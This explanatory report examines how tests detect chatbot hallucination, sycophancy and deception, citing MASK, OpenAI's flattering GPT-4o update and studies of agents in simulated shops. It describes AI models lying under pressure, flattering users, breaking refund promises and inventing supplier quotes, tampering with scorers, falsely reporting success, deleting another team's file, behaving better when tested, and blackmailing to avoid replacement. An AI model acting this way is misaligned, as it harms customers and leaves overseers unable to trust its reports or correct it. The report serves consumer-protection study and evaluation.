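Software can do some of the checking instead. One method, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the meanings of its answers. This would have caught the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave. The method detects guessing by looking for answers that differ, so it would miss an old tax rate that the model gives every time.

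Another method, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, uses a program called SAFE to split a long answer into single claims and search Google for evidence on each. SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE to be right in 76. Such a program can make fewer mistakes than a tired person, but like a chatbot, it can rely on false information from websites.

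Automatic graders also distort the measured error rate when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of a shop's chatbot answers are false, and a grader mislabels 5% of the false answers and 5% of the true ones. In 1,000 answers, it would correctly flag 19 of the 20 false ones and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 true ones. The measured error rate would be 6.8%, more than three times the real one. The shop could correct this by having staff review the 68 flagged answers and a sample of the rest.

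Checks work better when the company already has the correct answer. In a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, three graders compare each document with the source files, and the model gets no credit for a task if it makes one serious fabrication. A shop could similarly check each answer against its returns policy before the customer sees it. In *Moffatt*, the chatbot's answer contradicted the page it linked to, so comparing the two would probably have caught the mistake.

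## Can tests detect flattery and deliberate deception?

If testers give a model a reason to flatter users or contradict facts it can recall, they can catch it doing so. Factual benchmarks mostly consist of neutral questions, so they measure what a model can recall but not what it will tell a customer who hopes for a different answer. Models also often recognise a test and behave better, so passing one is weaker evidence than it seems.

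Suppose an electronics shop gives its chatbot a list of known faults, including a phone battery that often fails within a year, and tells it to keep customers confident in the phone. The chatbot correctly mentions the battery when a tester asks what is on the list, but says no when a customer asks whether the battery has any known problems. A more knowledgeable model would not help the customer, because the chatbot already had this information.

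### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to mislead. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, wrote 1,500 examples and kept 500 of them secret. Each concerns a fact they could check, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%.

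One prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for someone whom the truth would embarrass. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts, the researchers add two indirect questions. They treat the neutral answers as the model's belief only if these agree with one another. A second language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. With the poverty rate, the possible results include these:

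| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4% each time | 11.4% | Accurate and honest |
| 11.4% each time | 4% | Accurate, but a lie |
| 15% each time | 15% | Inaccurate, but honest |
| Different each time | 4% | No belief, so not a lie |
| 11.4% each time | Avoids giving a figure | Evasive, so not a lie |

The fourth row excludes ordinary guessing from the results. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday, so it would have had no consistent answer to contradict.

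MASK includes six kinds of pressure. One kind gives the model the facts privately in its system prompt while encouraging it to tell the user a false story, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains. The electronics shop's chatbot is in the same position. For these tests, the researchers can skip the neutral questions because the prompt already contains the facts.

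In early 2025, the share of examples in which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate but tended to be less honest. Instructing two older Llama models to be honest and truthful raised their honesty scores by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points, but both still lied in many cases.

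The automatic grading behind these rates agreed with human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150 examples, so small gaps between models mean little. The main honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model could get 100% by dodging every question. No model that Ren and colleagues show was openly honest in more than 46% of examples. Some prompts also ask the model to write something false for the user to show other people, which is different from misleading the user. A shop's customers are most at risk from a model that misleads its users, so a regulator would need separate results for that.

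MASK's definition of lying also excludes omissions, such as a chatbot recommending the phone without mentioning the battery. US consumer law, however, can treat silence about an important fact as deceptive.

Companies can set their own passing scores. In August 2025 xAI, which makes Grok, said it would accept a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK benchmark. It reported 43% for Grok 4 that month and 49% for one version of Grok 4.1 in November. Both met the limit, though few customers would find such rates acceptable.

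### How a flattering update passed OpenAI's checks

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the failure in unusual detail. The company had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested individually. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

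Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It tested for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, not to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI later said it had made "the wrong call" in releasing the new version on the basis of the good results despite the testers' concerns.

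By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the older version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to stop a release, even when user trials look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but customers have to trust the company to make them. That December, 42 attorneys general asked AI companies for sycophancy tests and outside auditors.

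### How often models flatter, and what it does to people

User trials are a poor way to detect flattery because people like being flattered. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

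Flattery can also make a chatbot seem less biased than it is. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with participants made their political views more extreme and more certain. Participants saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and one that challenged them as highly biased. A company that measured political slant by asking its customers could therefore make its chatbot more sycophantic while believing the chatbot had become fairer.

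Testers can measure sycophancy without asking users what they think, by telling a model that its answer is wrong and seeing whether it changes the answer. Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) did this with maths and medical questions and reported sycophancy in 58% of cases. That total includes the roughly 44% of cases in which the model changed a wrong answer to a right one, which is what a customer would want, and the roughly 15% in which it changed a right answer to a wrong one. The 15% figure is a much better measure of harm, and reporting only the total would make the models look almost four times as bad.

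Newer tests suggest that flattery has become less common in some products but remains common in others. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5% for its predecessor. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its own tests, lists a sycophancy rate of 17.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November 2026. The model scored 30.7% on a separate test for "dark patterns", or manipulative tactics. OpenAI and Gray Swan used different prompts, so their sycophancy rates can't be compared directly.

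### Models trained to win sales

A business could make a model misleading simply by rewarding it for sales. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote competing sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on each pair of pitches and chose one. The researchers then trained one version of each model on the winning pitches alone and another on the winning pitches and the customers' comments.

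The researchers compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 other products, and used GPT-4o to flag pitches that misrepresented the product. For one watch case, the original Llama or Qwen pitch made no claim about the material. After training with comments, the model described the case as "soft and flexible silicone", which was not in the product description. A shop that published this pitch would be making an unsupported express claim, even though nobody had told the model to invent anything.

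The paper's summary links a 6.3% rise in sales to a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. But those two figures come from different training methods, and the full results are less tidy:

| Model | Trained on | Win rate against the original | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
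| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The 14% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. With roughly a thousand products, that difference could easily be chance. Qwen's misleading pitches increased more, yet its sales barely improved, so these results do not show that deception increased sales.

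The broader pattern is more convincing. El and Zou also trained the models to win votes and attract attention on social media, and harmful content became more common in 18 of their 20 comparisons. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so a business would have a reason to train a model this way. It would see the extra sales at once, but it would find the invented silicone only if it checked pitches against product descriptions.

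### Simulated shops and hidden promotion

Agents can mislead people without being specially trained to if their instructions emphasise profit strongly enough. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and tells them to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund for an out-of-date snack and then decided not to pay, reasoning that every dollar counted. The model also promised each of several suppliers that it would buy only from them, and invented lower quotes from competitors to get better prices.

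Promising a refund with no intention of paying it is clearly deception, but a test of single answers would miss it, because the message to the customer was polite and only the missing payment made it false. To detect it, the tester had to follow the agent's later actions and its accounts. However, the agent had been told to do whatever it takes, an instruction few real shops would give, and the model showed signs of realising that the business was simulated. The test therefore shows that such an agent can deceive customers, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in a real shop.

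Hidden promotion is harder to detect from a chatbot's answers. Brian Tang and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that worked personalised advertisements into its replies and tested it on 179 people. The participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and preferred replies with unlabelled ones. As with flattery, a company that judged its chatbot by customer satisfaction would favour the deceptive replies.

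Salvi and colleagues' experiment with e-books offers a better test. Because they chose the sponsored books at random, they could measure the steering from the extra sales of those books, even if every sentence the chatbot wrote about them was true. A regulator could use the same method on a shopping assistant, but only if the company disclosed which products were sponsored or let the regulator change the list. An outsider who saw a chatbot praise one brand of headphones could not tell whether the brand had paid for the praise or made good headphones.

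### Cheating on a task and deceiving a customer

Many recent tests measure how often agents cheat, which is related to deception but not the same. Gray Swan, which published its results on December 1, 2026, gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts the runs in which they take an illegitimate shortcut, such as tampering with the program that scores them. The cheating rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

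The margins of error are wide. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain, but chance cannot explain the gap between 4% and 63%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That was cheating, because it reached its goal by causing damage it should have avoided. It would not have deceived anyone if it had reported the deletion, but it finished without filing a report, so the person who had assigned the task might have believed that all was well. An agent can also deceive without cheating, by following the rules, failing and then claiming that it succeeded.

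When a coding agent takes a shortcut and then falsely reports success, the false report usually matters more to customers. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked for such reports in 8,600 real sessions of people using agents to write software, and found severe cases in about 2% of them. One agent said it had finished converting a set of software tests, but it had deleted a test it could not convert. A client without programming skills would have no way to notice. The sessions came from one public collection and one organisation's own work, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

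Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated or lied is not a reliable check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that cheating could mislead users when success is hard to verify. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes the institute's tests of five models on computer-security tasks, where four had cheating rates between 9.1% and 14.1%. When testers asked the models about the banned shortcuts they had taken, the models described them as wrong in fewer than half of cases. GPT-4o did better in the MASK study, where its answers about whether it had lied matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of cases, which still leaves about one in six wrong.

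### When a model recognises the test

A test predicts how a model will treat customers only if the model behaves the same way with them as it does in the test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Language models can also behave differently when tested, even if nobody programmed them to.

Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave several models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given a random pair with one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test conversation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have improved much since then, and those in Vohra and Ravikiran's 2026 audit usually recognised the test.

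Models often behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 worked as an agent at a fictional company and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This does not prove that recognising the test caused the restraint, because something else could have influenced both what the model wrote and what it did. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, found more direct evidence that year by altering a model's written reasoning. The model hid its actions less often when they strengthened the idea that it was in a test, and more often when they removed that idea.

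Suppose a chatbot misleads 5% of customers when it treats the conversation as real, but only 0.5% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of test conversations, the tester will measure a rate of:

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

The real rate is more than three times the measured rate. A larger test would only make the regulator more confident in the wrong number. If a later version of the model detected every test, the measured rate would fall to 0.5%, even though customers would be no better off.

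Failing a test is still good evidence of a fault, but passing is weaker evidence that there is none, especially if the test looks artificial. Ren and colleagues avoided names such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company" to make their tests look more realistic, and testers can also reuse real customers' questions. Samples of real conversations, like the ones Zhang examined, mostly avoid the problem, but normally only the company running a chatbot has them. A regulator could reasonably give more weight to a company's error rate in ordinary use than to its score on a published test.

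### Does "deception" wrongly imply intent?

Some researchers object that words such as "lie" and "deceive" attribute a human state of mind to a program that produces probable text. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI (2025) compared research on scheming models to the 1970s experiments that claimed to teach apes language. They argued that both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, lacked proper comparisons and read human motives into the results. A model that writes a false press statement may be playing the role its prompt describes.

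The objection partly holds for MASK. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts a belief and aims to make someone accept it as true, but they assume that aim from the situations they wrote and do not test for it. They also acknowledge the debate about whether models have beliefs, and use "belief" to mean answers that stay consistent when the model is not under pressure.

*When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes experiments in which agents faced with an impossible programming task often cheated to pass, and often wrote that they were taking a dishonest route. Such written reasoning can suggest deliberate deception, but it is also generated text and may not reflect what produced the behaviour. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent.

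Consumer protection can likewise work without settling whether a chatbot intends to deceive. The electronics shop's chatbot answers a question about the battery correctly for a tester but incorrectly for a customer. That difference is measurable and predicts which customers will lose money. US law does not require intent either, as the case over Chrysler's fuel economy advertising showed.

However, the word can mislead people about who is responsible. "The chatbot lied" sounds a little like Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was answerable for its own words. The shop told its chatbot to keep customers confident, and a developer chose rewards that made the underlying model sycophantic. When intent matters, as in Florida's claim for penalties for wilful violations, the court will want to know what the company and its managers knew. A developer's own sycophancy tests would be good evidence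 of that, so a company that expects a bad result could have a reason not to run them.
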